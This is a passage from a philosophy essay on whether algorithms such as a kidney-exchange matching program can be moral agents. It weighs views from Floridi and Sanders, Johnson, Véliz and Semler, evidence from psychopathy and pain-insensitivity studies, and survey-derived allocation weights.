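The third premise is the hardest to defend, because arithmetic has an agreed specification and morality has none. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip was getting some divisions wrong, and these were recognizable as errors because people agree on what division is. If a machine makes a moral judgment that we reject, the judgment may be an error or may reflect a different view of morality.

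In the four-pair kidney exchange example, with the hard-to-match patient at 95%, the American points favour the two-way swap and the British criteria favour the three-way one. With the same patients and donors, two patients get kidneys under the American scheme and three under the British one. Both programs would be working correctly, whereas if two calculators gave different answers to 7 × 8, at least one would be broken.

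Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer, and one of the two countries may be making a moral mistake. But an engineer needs something to check the program against, and can't use a right answer that nobody can identify.

A defender of the analogy can reply that a policy supplies a local specification. The British criteria determine which of two sets of exchanges is better, unless they tie on all five. A tester can list every possible matching in a small pool, rank them by hand and check whether the program picks the best. Calculators also depend on local conventions, so two of them can give different answers and each be correct by its own convention. Typing 2 + 3 × 4 gives 20 on many cheap calculators, which work from left to right, and 14 on a scientific one, which multiplies first.

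This reply succeeds for one of the four meanings. The matching program can conform to a standard that people have set, and a tester can check whether it does. Its symbols need only the derived meaning that the staff give them. But the two calculators differ only in how they read what someone typed, and their makers would agree that five fours are twenty. The British and American schemes differ on who should get a kidney. A program could also conform perfectly to a terrible policy. If an exchange gave 500 points for a high income, a program that followed this rule would pass every test that the present one passes.

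Policies also have gaps. A points table covers only what its designers thought of, whereas any two whole numbers have a sum even if no one has ever added them. Some philosophers go further and say that no set of rules could capture moral judgment. Moor replies that people manage to act well without an algorithm that settles every case, and he asks why a robot couldn't use a procedure like ours, whatever that is. He may be right about some future robot, but the matching program has no such procedure. When the points tie, it uses something like the order of the file.

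Morality also differs from arithmetic in that we care why people did something as well as what they did. The sum of 7 and 5 is 12 whether someone counts, looks it up or guesses. But if a man returns a lost wallet only because he has noticed a camera, we think less of him, even though the owner is no worse off. The calculator analogy therefore works best if the morality of an action can be separated from the mind of whoever performs it.

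### Morality without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) attempt this separation and call the result "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, meaning that it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. In their view, an agent is a moral agent if it can perform actions that cause good or evil, even if it lacks free will, mental states or responsibility.

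Floridi and Sanders imagine two agents, H and W, who treat hospital patients. Each takes in information about the patient, decides what to do and learns from earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One agent is a human being and the other is a piece of software, but we can't tell which is which from the description. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if fitting this description is enough to make the human a moral agent, it is enough to make the software one too.

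Floridi and Sanders accept the objection that nobody can sensibly blame software, but they distinguish being *accountable* for something (being its source) from being *responsible* for it (deserving praise or blame). A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child is the source of something good, even though the search is a game to the dog. If software is the source of something bad, people can repair or delete it without blaming it.

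Most of the argument depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the *level of abstraction*, the set of features that an observer takes into account. They illustrate it with a machine that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes and beads, which learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position on the board and each bead for a move. After every game, the operator added beads for moves that had gone well and removed beads for moves that had led to defeat. Someone who watched only the games would see the machine's play change with experience, while someone who could also see inside the boxes would find one fixed rule for choosing a bead and another for updating the boxes. For Floridi and Sanders, the machine is an agent at the level of the games but not at the level of the boxes.

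The matching program is interactive, and once it has the file it searches through branches without further prompting. But it doesn't change its rules in response to experience, so it fails their test for being an agent. It could pass if the observer saw only its results. The American exchange began to rank some matches differently after October 2019, when the new points took effect, and such an observer might conclude that the program had learned to favour children. The program would then count as an agent because the observer couldn't see the people who had changed the points. A patient who missed out on a kidney because of the change would want to hear from those people.

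*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) instead uses the same levels of abstraction to show how human moral agents and computers differ. It also examines whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

Floridi and Sanders also suggest treating morality as a threshold on the quantities an observer can measure. On their definition, an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any violates it. An exchange might require, for instance, that no proposed transplant have a positive crossmatch. A program can meet that requirement without a mind, so the definition is a good account of conforming to a standard. But people still have to choose the threshold, and they could choose a bad one.

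### Johnson's objection

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that any description which separates a computer's behaviour from the people who design and use it is the wrong one for deciding whether the computer is a moral agent. She starts from a traditional account of action, which has five conditions:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an *intending to act*.
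2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving an arm.
3. The internal states cause what the agent does.
4. What the agent does has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks that computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states. The matching program's calculations cause it to write a list of swaps, the list leads to operations, and the operations help some people while others go without. But the program has no intending to act. In Johnson's example of an intending to act, two men, John and Jack, have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both have a gun within reach, but only John shoots. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, which Johnson traces to John's freedom.

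Someone might answer that a computer can also do different things in the same circumstances. Given the same file, a matching program with a lottery could pick pair 1 on one run and pair 3 on the next. Johnson replies that this needn't be the kind of freedom people have, and it would be strange to say that adding a random number generator had made the program free. But she also says that we can't know whether a computer's lack of determinism is like ours in the way that matters morally, and she calls our own mysterious. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt that computers are moral agents, but it isn't enough to support her conclusion that they never can be.

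Johnson also claims that computers are *moral entities*. Unlike a falling rock, they have a place in morality, because people design them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways and use them for a purpose. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Nobody is operating the mine when it explodes, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions still explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded under a footstep. Johnson says we should examine the designer, the artefact and the user, since all three contribute to what happens.

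Suppose the patient in pair 3 loses her chance of a kidney because of the order of the input file. Floridi and Sanders would probably recommend repairing the program. Johnson would too, but she would also ask why the designer let the solver break ties and why the exchange kept using it that way. Her approach is more useful for the matching program, because there are people who could answer those questions. Floridi and Sanders have a stronger case when many teams have written parts of a system and it keeps changing in use, making it hard to trace a bad result to anyone. Even then, calling the system accountable wouldn't give the people it harmed anyone to talk to.

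### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a machine's lack of a mind matters even if the machine always makes the right choice. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but much of their argument would apply to any machine that makes life-and-death decisions. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes. On one account these are a belief and a desire, and on another the agent has to regard something as counting in favour of the action.
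2. Machines don't have such attitudes.
3. So machines can't act for any reasons, including the right ones.
4. It is wrong, other things being equal, to leave life-and-death decisions to something that can't act for the right reasons.
5. Therefore, it is wrong, other things being equal, to leave those decisions to machines.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the fourth premise with the case of a sociopathic soldier who obeys all the laws of war but is unmoved by any moral reason. Most people would be uneasy about sending him into battle, and more uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy. *Robots and Respect* defends a related intuition, that there is something ethically problematic about letting machines choose targets even in restricted settings where the case for it is strong. Purves and his colleagues accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could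 outweigh their objection to such machines.

Philosophers disagree about whether machines could have the required attitudes. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, holds that a system has beliefs and other such states if its internal states play the right roles, and that many artificial systems already meet this condition. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. Both deny that a moral agent has to be conscious, which other philosophers dispute. The matching program seems to lack these attitudes on either view, so the premise that matters for kidney exchange is the one about leaving decisions to something that lacks the right reasons.

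### Two surgeons

A right action done for the right reasons has what philosophers call *moral worth*. Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits have both defended the view that an action has moral worth when the person does it for the reasons that make it right.

Suppose two surgeons each turn away a woman who wants to donate a kidney but whose remaining kidney might not cope on its own. Both decisions are right. The first surgeon refuses because the woman could end up on dialysis, and the second because harm to a donor would spoil the hospital's safety record. The refusal is right because of the danger to the woman, so only the first surgeon's refusal has moral worth. If the record stopped counting harm to donors, the second surgeon might go ahead and operate.

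The right reason doesn't have to be a thought about morality. Arpaly discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. She argues that Huck deserves credit if he helps because Jim is a human being like himself. On this view, a machine wouldn't need to use the word "right" to act well, but it would have to respond to the danger or need that makes the action right.

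Suppose a program screens donors by rejecting anyone whose kidney function is below a certain number, and it rejects the same woman. The program has no concern for her or for the hospital's record, so its decision has no moral worth, but she is as safe as she would be with either surgeon.

### Does the lack of right reasons wrong the patient?

The woman whose surgeon was thinking of the hospital's record might be hurt to learn it, but she would have little to complain about in how he treated her. In other cases, bad reasons do seem to wrong someone even when the choice itself was acceptable. Suppose a coordinator has to choose between the two type B patients in the three-pair graph, and passes over the one in pair 3 because she dislikes his accent. She could have chosen pair 1 fairly by tossing a coin, but she has wronged the patient in pair 3 by rejecting him for his accent.

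The matching program has no bad motives, such as dislike of a patient's accent, so Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's conclusion depends on the claim that a life-and-death decision is objectionable if it rests on no reasons at all. A coin toss seems to be a counterexample. A coin can't act for reasons, yet many people would think tossing one the most respectful way to choose between two patients with equal claims.

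They could answer that the coordinator is the one who acts when she tosses a coin, and that she has a good reason, which is to give both patients an equal chance. This seems right, but the same is true of the matching program. The people who gave children extra points acted too, and may have done so for the right reasons. The program carries out their decision, as the coin carries out hers. The weapons that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have in mind are different, because even the people who built a weapon might not understand why it chose its target. In that case there may be no human reason for choosing that particular person.

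Semler thinks that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even when their answers are reliable and accurate, because it turns what should be moral actions into mere behaviours. The people who set the American points did act, but their decisions were about categories of patients, so when the program leaves out the patient in pair 3, she could say that nobody ever made a decision about her.

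That complaint deserves some weight, but it applies to many decisions that involve no computer. A clerk who works down a waiting list doesn't consider whether each person deserves their place, and people often want a rule for that reason, since an official who considers everyone individually can have favourites. The alternative might also leave someone without a kidney, if a conscientious committee working by hand found two transplants where the program would have found three.

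In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor distinguishes between whether a decider is competent and whether it is appropriate to use it. In his example, a robot is competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, but she would probably still prefer to decide for herself, and she would be justified. A patient has a similar right to refuse a kidney, but she has no right to decide who else gets one, so someone or something else has to choose among the patients.

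The kidney-matching program does not act for the right reasons, so it seems to deserve no credit. But this does not seem to wrong the patients, as long as people chose the rules for good reasons. If those people let the order of the file break ties because they never thought about it, the patient in pair 3 has a complaint against them.

### Moral understanding

To choose good rules, people need to know more than which choices are right. They need *moral understanding*, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong that is good enough to explain it and to judge new cases. The philosopher Alison Hills has given an influential account of the abilities this involves. Take the judgment that a ten-year-old should get a kidney before an adult who is otherwise like her, because years of kidney failure could stunt her growth. On Hills's account, someone who understands why this is so can usually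 do the following:

- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in her own words;
- reach the judgment herself from the fact about growth;
- reach the right judgment in a similar case from a similar fact;
- give the right reason when she is told only the judgment;
- give the right reason for a similar judgment.

The extra points that the American system gives patients who registered before they turned 18 show why the similar cases matter. A girl who registers the day after her eighteenth birthday gets no extra points, even if she is still growing. A man who registered at 17 and is still waiting at 30 keeps his, though he stopped growing long ago. Someone who understood that growth was the reason for the points would see that it supports the girl's claim but not the man's. There may be a different good reason to let him keep his points, such as not penalising people for a long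 wait. The program gives the right answer for the ten-year-old without having any of the abilities on the list.

People can also have the right answer without the abilities. Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to realise that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a reliable friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong. But she can't say why, and she may have no idea what to think about eggs or leather. If she gives up meat only because her friend said so, she does the right thing without responding to what makes it right, so her action lacks the moral worth it could have had. A listener can learn an answer from a single sentence, but she usually has to think through the reasons herself before she understands it.

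Taking a moral answer on trust can still be the best thing to do. A surgeon whose brother needs a kidney should probably let a colleague decide which patient comes first, because she has good reason to distrust her judgment. The patients are better off if she defers. But if she defers on every such question, she may never learn to judge a case that her colleague hasn't seen.

Gudmunsen describes a "moral decision machine" that could respond to moral reasons but wouldn't be responsible for what it did, because it would rely on *moral deference*, taking its moral answers from others. The matching program also gets its moral answers from other people, as points, but unlike Gudmunsen's machine, it can't respond to the reasons behind them.

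The exchange's staff trust the program too, but they needn't be in Eleanor's position. A coordinator may understand why three transplants are usually better than two but be unable to search millions of cycles to find the third. When she accepts the program's answer, she is relying on it for the search, as she might rely on a calculator for long division. But if she also accepts, without knowing why, that a sensitisation score of 95% should outweigh an extra transplant, she is taking a moral answer on trust from the people who wrote the table.

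## Whether grasping another person's pain requires feeling

Hills's list of abilities includes explaining and inferring but not feeling, so a person who had never been in pain could seemingly explain why one patient should get a kidney before another, and judge new cases well. Many people find that hard to accept. Dialysis can cause cramps and exhaustion, and a donor wakes from surgery sore, so someone who had never felt pain might seem to miss the point of any rule meant to spare people these things. If that is right, a machine that feels nothing can't have moral understanding, however much its programmers tell it about the people affected.

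### Experience, access and sentience

*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or burn a hand. A mental state is *access conscious* if memory, reasoning and other mental systems can use its content. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. *Artificial Persons* (2026) treats sentience as more specific than phenomenal consciousness, because an experience can also be neutral, as seeing a square usually is.

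A woman who burns her hand on a stove has all three. The burn hurts, and she can also remember it, describe it to a doctor and decide to buy oven gloves. Philosophers imagine a *zombie* that is physically identical to her but has no experiences. It still snatches its hand away, swears and buys the gloves, but it has only access consciousness. The kidney-matching program has hardly any access consciousness. A patient's age may change a sum, but the program can't mention the age in an explanation or use it to make a plan.

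### Véliz's moral zombies

Philosophers usually bring in zombies to argue about whether the mind is purely physical. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, uses them to ask whether anything could be a moral agent without being sentient. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect vulnerable people, insult its friends and betray them, much as people do, but it would never feel guilt, sympathy or pain. Véliz thinks that algorithms are already something like this in a few areas of life, such as hiring. Her argument can be set out as follows:

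1. A moral agent must be capable of moral responsibility, which means being answerable to others for what it does.
2. Responsibility requires moral understanding. The agent has to recognise other people's interests and claims as reasons.
3. Understanding what it means to inflict pain requires experience of pain.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore, algorithms lack the understanding that responsibility requires, and they are not moral agents.

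Véliz's premise about experience requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. She accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

Véliz admits that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, but says she can't prove it of rocks either. The question is harder for more complex AI systems. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a deep disagreement between biological naturalists, who regard consciousness as a biological phenomenon, and computational functionalists, who think it doesn't depend on what a system is made of. Hardly anyone on either side would suspect an integer program of being in pain, so it is reasonable to assume that a kidney-matching algorithm feels nothing.

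The argument has a gap, though, because it moves from pain to morality in general. Someone who had never felt pain might still see that it is unfair to let the order of a file decide who gets a kidney. Véliz could answer that the unfairness is serious only because of what life is like without a working kidney. That answer works well for transplants but less well for breaking a promise to a dead friend, which may be wrong even if nobody suffers.

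Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an "internal moral lab". When we think about doing something that would hurt another person, we remember being hurt and flinch, which helps stop us. She follows the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. For an AI that feels nothing, she writes, values can at most be "items on a list", perhaps ranked by numerical weight.

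This is a fair description of the American points table, but the table is a list because its designers made it one, not because the solver feels nothing. A clerk with a bad back who added up the points by hand would get the same total. If the solver began to feel pain, it would still choose the matching with the most points. Feeling could improve a decision only if the decision-maker could use what it felt.

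### Her replies to three objections

A functionalist about morality would say that a machine is a moral agent if it behaves like one in every respect. Véliz doubts that anyone will build such a machine, because she thinks no set of instructions can capture morality. Instructions give a machine only a *proxy*, something easy to check that stands in for what matters. Suppose a programmer wants a machine not to make people suffer and tells it not to make them cry. The machine then can't vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the machine will eventually encounter a case nobody thought of.

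The vaccine example shows that a list of rules can go wrong, but it doesn't show that feeling would prevent such mistakes, since the programmer who wrote the bad rule has felt plenty of pain. Véliz gives more weight to another reply, that calling algorithms moral agents may let the people who design and run them escape blame and become reckless. This is a good reason to be careful about what we say, including in kidney exchange, where a hospital might be tempted to tell a patient that "the computer" left her out. But it isn't evidence about what algorithms are. Two people can also share responsibility for the same harm, so blaming a machine wouldn't necessarily excuse its maker.

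Some AI researchers think advanced systems will have something like motives. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI pursuing almost any goal would develop "basic drives" to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. Véliz replies that the word "drive" is misleading, because hunger moves us by being felt, while a machine merely finds efficient ways to do what people designed it to do. She concludes that an agent can change what it does in response to reasons only if it can feel moved by them. But the example of hunger shows only that feelings are one way of being moved. Whether they are the only way is the point in dispute.

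The remaining objection is that algorithms fall short of moral agency because they aren't intelligent enough. On this view, a chess program can't give up chess for charity work because it can only play chess. Véliz answers that if it objected to chess and could act against its programming, it could at least switch itself off in protest. She also appeals to the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If that is true, making a system more intelligent won't by itself make it care about people. She gives the example of psychopaths, who may be very intelligent but feel no remorse. Psychopaths are sentient, but this doesn't contradict her view, because she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient.

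### Semler's unfeeling agent

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team of engineers and philosophers trying to build a moral agent. They can give their robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. Semler argues that the robot could have each of four capacities that a moral agent needs.

One is the capacity to act. On the standard account, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country will take her passport to Zurich, but the belief needn't feel like anything. Someone may want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling a craving for it. Desire is the hardest case for Semler, because some theories tie desire to pleasure. She replies that if getting what we want causes the pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire.

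A moral agent also needs moral concepts, and Semler considers the concept of pain. She distinguishes a first-personal concept, which includes what pain feels like, from a third-personal one, which we use when somebody else is hurt. Suppose the robot has everything in the concept except the feeling. It knows that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know what it owes others and how to fulfil those obligations. The robot's concept is incomplete, but she points out that nobody possesses any concept in full.

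The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno sets a higher standard. He compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about red that sighted people make, but Rodogno thinks she can't grasp how colours affect people's moods, since that depends on how the colours look. In his view, someone who has never felt moral emotions similarly can't fully grasp what "morally wrong" means. Semler answers that it would be odd to say the blind woman has no concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people, and even learn why from neuroscience.

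Semler's answer is convincing about what it takes to have the concept of pain at all, but how well an agent needs to grasp the concept may depend on its job. A donor who asks whether the operation will hurt may only need to know how long the soreness lasts and whether tablets control it, which the robot could tell her. If she asks whether it is worse than childbirth, the robot could still report what other women have said, as a male surgeon would have to.

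Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. The agent must notice what is morally relevant, treat it as a reason, and be able to change its decision accordingly. For example, a man walking home notices that the shorter path would mean injuring a bystander, counts this against taking it, and takes the longer one. None of this seems to require him to feel anything, but Véliz thinks he would have to feel moved by the reason. Semler grants that people often do, and that such feelings help them act quickly and well. But feelings such as fear or self-interest can also push people toward the wrong choice, and then they have to reason against them.

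The last capacity is moral understanding. Semler adopts Hills's list and says that no item on it requires feeling. She also separates *cognitive empathy*, the ability to represent what another person is feeling, from *affective empathy*, sharing that feeling. The robot could work out that a patient is frightened and take that into account without being frightened itself.

Véliz could reply that people understand unfamiliar suffering by building on suffering they have experienced. Semler is suspicious of this reply because a woman who has been sad can't claim on that basis to understand depression, and we know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though we can't imagine how it feels. These examples show that a little experience isn't enough to understand every kind of suffering, but not that experience is unnecessary. Even if having felt sad doesn't tell people what depression is like,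 it may still be part of why they see depression as bad. Semler acknowledges that everyone in her examples is conscious and that her claim about wholly unfeeling agents is partly speculative. She concludes more firmly that those who think feeling is required must now explain why.

### Motivation and "true" moral agency

An agent could know everything about pain and still not try to prevent it. Semler therefore considers the objection that morality also requires motivation, which may depend on feeling. If only the prospect of feeling good could motivate us, we would do every good deed for pleasure, which most philosophers deny. Kant's followers hold that reason alone can lead someone to do her duty. Semler adds that an unfeeling agent could want other people to be well off, and might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

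This answer is stronger against the view that people act for pleasure than against Véliz. Someone can help a stranger for the stranger's sake and still be moved by a feeling, such as pity. Semler needs a desire that motivates action without any feeling, and it is hard to settle whether such a desire would amount to caring. An unfeeling robot with a strong desire for donors' safety might check the anaesthetic twice, sacrifice its own upgrades to pay for better monitors, and never lose interest. Many people would say that it cared in every way that matters to the donor, while others would say that it only behaved as though it cared.

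Critics might also object that Semler's robot falls short of true moral agency. Philosophers define moral agency in several ways, and she replies that the robot meets the definition she has chosen, since it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Anyone who says that only conscious actions count has to explain why, in a way that doesn't exclude the many things people do without thinking, such as catching a child who slips. But Semler's opponents can avoid excluding these actions by requiring the agent to be conscious in general, while allowing some of its actions to be automatic. She accepts that her argument won't persuade philosophers who tie responsibility to emotion.

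Véliz's premise about pain combines at least three claims. Feeling might be necessary to know that pain is bad, to care that it is, or to deserve blame for causing it. A torturer can know that pain is bad for his victim and not care, which is part of why we blame him. So evidence for one claim may not support the others.

### Mary's first pain

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* recounts Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who learns every physical truth without ever leaving a black-and-white room. When she goes outside and sees a red tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to argue against the view that everything is physical. The idea behind it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, is that "no amount of knowledge of the physical information" is enough to know what an experience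 is like.

Suppose instead that Mary has seen every colour but has never felt pain or anything else unpleasant. She has read everything written about nerves and painkillers, and she has interviewed thousands of patients about what they would give up to make their pain stop. Then she gets a kidney stone and learns what pain is like. Kahane (2010) argues in *Feeling pain for the very first time* that such a person would also gain new *normative* knowledge, which is knowledge about what there is reason to do.

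If Kahane is right, Mary was missing something morally important before the stone, although she already believed, correctly and on excellent evidence, that pain is bad. Unlike Eleanor, who believed that eating meat was wrong because a friend said so, Mary concluded for herself that inflicting pain was wrong. She based that conclusion on her interviewees' reports of the experience, and could apply it to cases nobody had told her about.

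Before the stone, Mary could say that leaving a donor without painkillers is wrong because it would hurt. If asked what is so bad about hurting, she could only say that people hate it and will do almost anything to end it. Afterwards she knows what they hate. The case suggests that someone can know *that* pain is bad without feeling, but can't fully grasp *why*. This partly supports Véliz, since moral understanding is a grasp of why things are right or wrong. Semler can reply that a deeper understanding doesn't show that there was none before, just as a man betrayed by a friend may understand disloyalty better without having been ignorant of it. Mary's earlier understanding would have been enough to make her give the donor painkillers.

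### A surgeon who has never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called *congenital insensitivity to pain*. As children, they can bite their tongues or walk on broken bones without noticing. One of them could in principle grow up to be a transplant surgeon. Would she understand what she was doing to a donor when she cut him open?

In one experiment, which *Walking a fine line* reviews, Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues scanned the brains of people who are insensitive to pain, and of a comparison group, while they observed others in pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which are also active when people are in pain themselves, responded in both groups. In the pain-insensitive group, activity in some other regions was higher in people who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy. *Pain suffering and the self* adds that pain-insensitive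 people find images of bodily damage distressing.

They may reach this response in a different way. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that the pain-insensitive people used additional areas at the front of the brain, and suggests that they may have been deliberately taking the other person's point of view. This is close to Semler's cognitive empathy, except that it seems to lead to real distress.

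In an earlier experiment by Danziger's group, from 2006, twelve people with the condition judged how much pain others were in. They did about as well as the comparison group with faces and with verbal descriptions of painful situations. When they watched videos of injuries with all visible and audible signs of pain removed, they gave lower ratings on average, and their ratings varied more. Those of the twelve with more emotional empathy judged the pain to be worse. The surgeon would therefore probably recognise a donor's pain from his expression or from a description of what had happened to him, but she might underestimate it if she saw the injury and he showed no sign of pain.

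These results count against a literal reading of Véliz's premise. People who have never felt physical pain can know that it is bad for others and care about it. But they do feel fear, grief and embarrassment, and their distress at other people's injuries is a bad feeling too. Véliz can therefore make the weaker claim that a moral agent must have felt something good or bad, not necessarily physical pain. No experiment on human beings can test that claim properly, because everyone available to study has felt something.

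### Psychopathy and the difference between knowing and caring

Psychopaths are the reverse case, because they can feel pain but seem to care little about other people's. Psychologists have tried to find out whether psychopaths also fail to understand that hurting people is wrong.

Much of this work uses a test for children in which the tester describes a misdeed and asks whether it would be all right if someone in authority allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three distinguish *conventional* wrongs from *moral* ones. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that pulling hair is wrong whatever the teacher says.

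In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the test to twenty men in British secure hospitals, ten of whom scored high on a standard checklist for psychopathy. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the study as influential and reports that the psychopathic men struggled to tell the two kinds of wrong apart. They tended to say that none of the acts was acceptable, even with permission, whereas one might have expected them to say that hitting people was fine if the rules allowed it. One explanation is that they lacked empathy, so they couldn't see that a victim's suffering makes hitting wrong in a way that talking in class isn't. But they may also have condemned everything because they wanted to look reformed and be released.

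Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version of the test that removed this advantage. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), they tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with people outside prison. They told participants in advance that people had judged half of the listed acts wrong even without any rule against them, and asked which. Someone who called every act a moral wrong would answer incorrectly for half of them. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did.

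Intelligence did predict performance, as did some parts of the score, including the part that measures emotional deficits such as a lack of remorse. Some link between feeling and moral knowledge therefore remains possible. But the result undermines the claim that psychopaths in general can't tell moral wrongs from broken rules, which had rested largely on very small samples. Véliz can still reply, because she says psychopaths can report what other people consider wrong without sharing the conviction. The 2012 test can't rule this out, since a prisoner could do well on it by knowing what other people think.

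Other studies have tried more directly to separate knowing from caring. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do the harm, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. This is consistent with psychopathic traits affecting what people are willing to do more than what they believe. However, students who score high on a questionnaire are very different from men in secure hospitals.

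The evidence is mixed. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual moral dilemmas test abstract principles and so miss judgments about causing distress. When its researchers asked members of the public about causing fear and physical harm, psychopathic traits did affect some of their judgments. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an American study that asked some people for their own opinion of an action and others for society's opinion. It suggests that people with more psychopathic traits differ partly in what they think society accepts and partly in what they personally accept.

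On balance, psychopathy is better evidence about caring than about knowing. Many psychopaths seem to know a good deal about what is wrong, and they differ from other people most clearly in how much it moves them. This supports Véliz's view that moral emotions matter for motivation in human beings. It doesn't show that every possible agent needs them, since Semler's robot is supposed to have a desire for others' welfare, which psychopaths lack. Véliz cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous, and suggests that they may be less sentient than other people. But pain-insensitive people can be distressed by other people's injuries, so a high tolerance for pain can't fully explain psychopaths' callousness.

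### Feeling and blame

Whether an unfeeling agent could deserve blame depends more on what blame is than on what the agent could know. Véliz points out that locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, because the robot doesn't value freedom. Semler agrees that some of our practices would be pointless with an unfeeling agent, such as praising it to make it happy. But she thinks it could still deserve praise if it did the right thing for the right reason.

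A person can deserve blame without being hurt by it. A surgeon who operates drunk and dies of a heart attack the same night still deserves blame for what happened to the donor, although he will never feel it. Véliz could say that the surgeon was at least the kind of being that could have felt it. Psychopaths are also a disputed case. Véliz follows philosophers who excuse them from full responsibility because they can't appreciate moral reasons, while Semler suggests that they may simply be bad moral agents. The experiments can show what a psychopath knows, but we would still have to decide how much someone without sympathy must know to deserve blame.

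Organisations raise a different problem for Véliz. We blame companies and governments, yet a company has no feelings apart from those of the people in it. If it is a moral agent in its own right, moral agency doesn't require the agent itself to be sentient. The natural reply is that its members are sentient and supply whatever understanding it has. Semler mentions this reply and so doesn't rest her case on companies. The organisation that runs a kidney exchange can answer for its points table and, unlike the matching program, it employs people who know what pain is like.

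Even if unfeeling moral agents are possible, we may not want them in every role. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) argues that we should not be indifferent to whether a moral agent is conscious. Two equally competent human doctors may be interchangeable, but a human and an unfeeling machine differ in ways that can matter for relationships and for some kinds of responsibility. The human has emotions. In Semler's view, she also has moral status, meaning that others have to take her interests into account, and the machine does not. *Artificial Persons* questions how closely moral status depends on feeling, since it treats what it calls the moral powers as a separate basis for that status.

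None of this gives much reason to want a solver that feels, because searching through millions of cycles involves no relationship with anyone. But if a donor dies during the operation, her family may want an apology, and a machine without feelings couldn't be sorry, even if it could accurately explain what went wrong.

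## What weights learned from surveys capture and leave out

A matching program can use people's moral judgments without having feelings. Its programmers can ask people which patients should come first and turn the answers into weights. Both this method and a committee's points table are forms of *formal value encoding*, which means putting moral values into a program as explicit rules, features or weights. Freedman and colleagues observe that committees often set weights in an opaque and ad hoc way. In 2016 and 2017, these researchers tried deriving the weights from surveys of the public instead.

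### From survey answers to scores

The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, to imagine that a country was writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each person listed four facts about patients that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often, with 80 responses for using it and 10 against. Aspects of health that people can partly control, such as diet and drug use, had 53 for and 5 against, and other aspects of health, such as cancer, had 44 for and 9 against. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 for and 5 against. The researchers kept only the top three.

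An open-ended survey shows what comes to people's minds, which may differ from what they think is relevant. The instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably led more people to name it. Only 9 responses favoured using criminal records, but Freedman and colleagues suggest that 30 people might have said yes to a direct question. A direct question might also have found more support for considering dependents. A patient's small children had no influence on the final weights, although few people had said that children shouldn't count.

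For the next survey, the researchers gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair, choosing who should get the only available kidney. They took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per pair.

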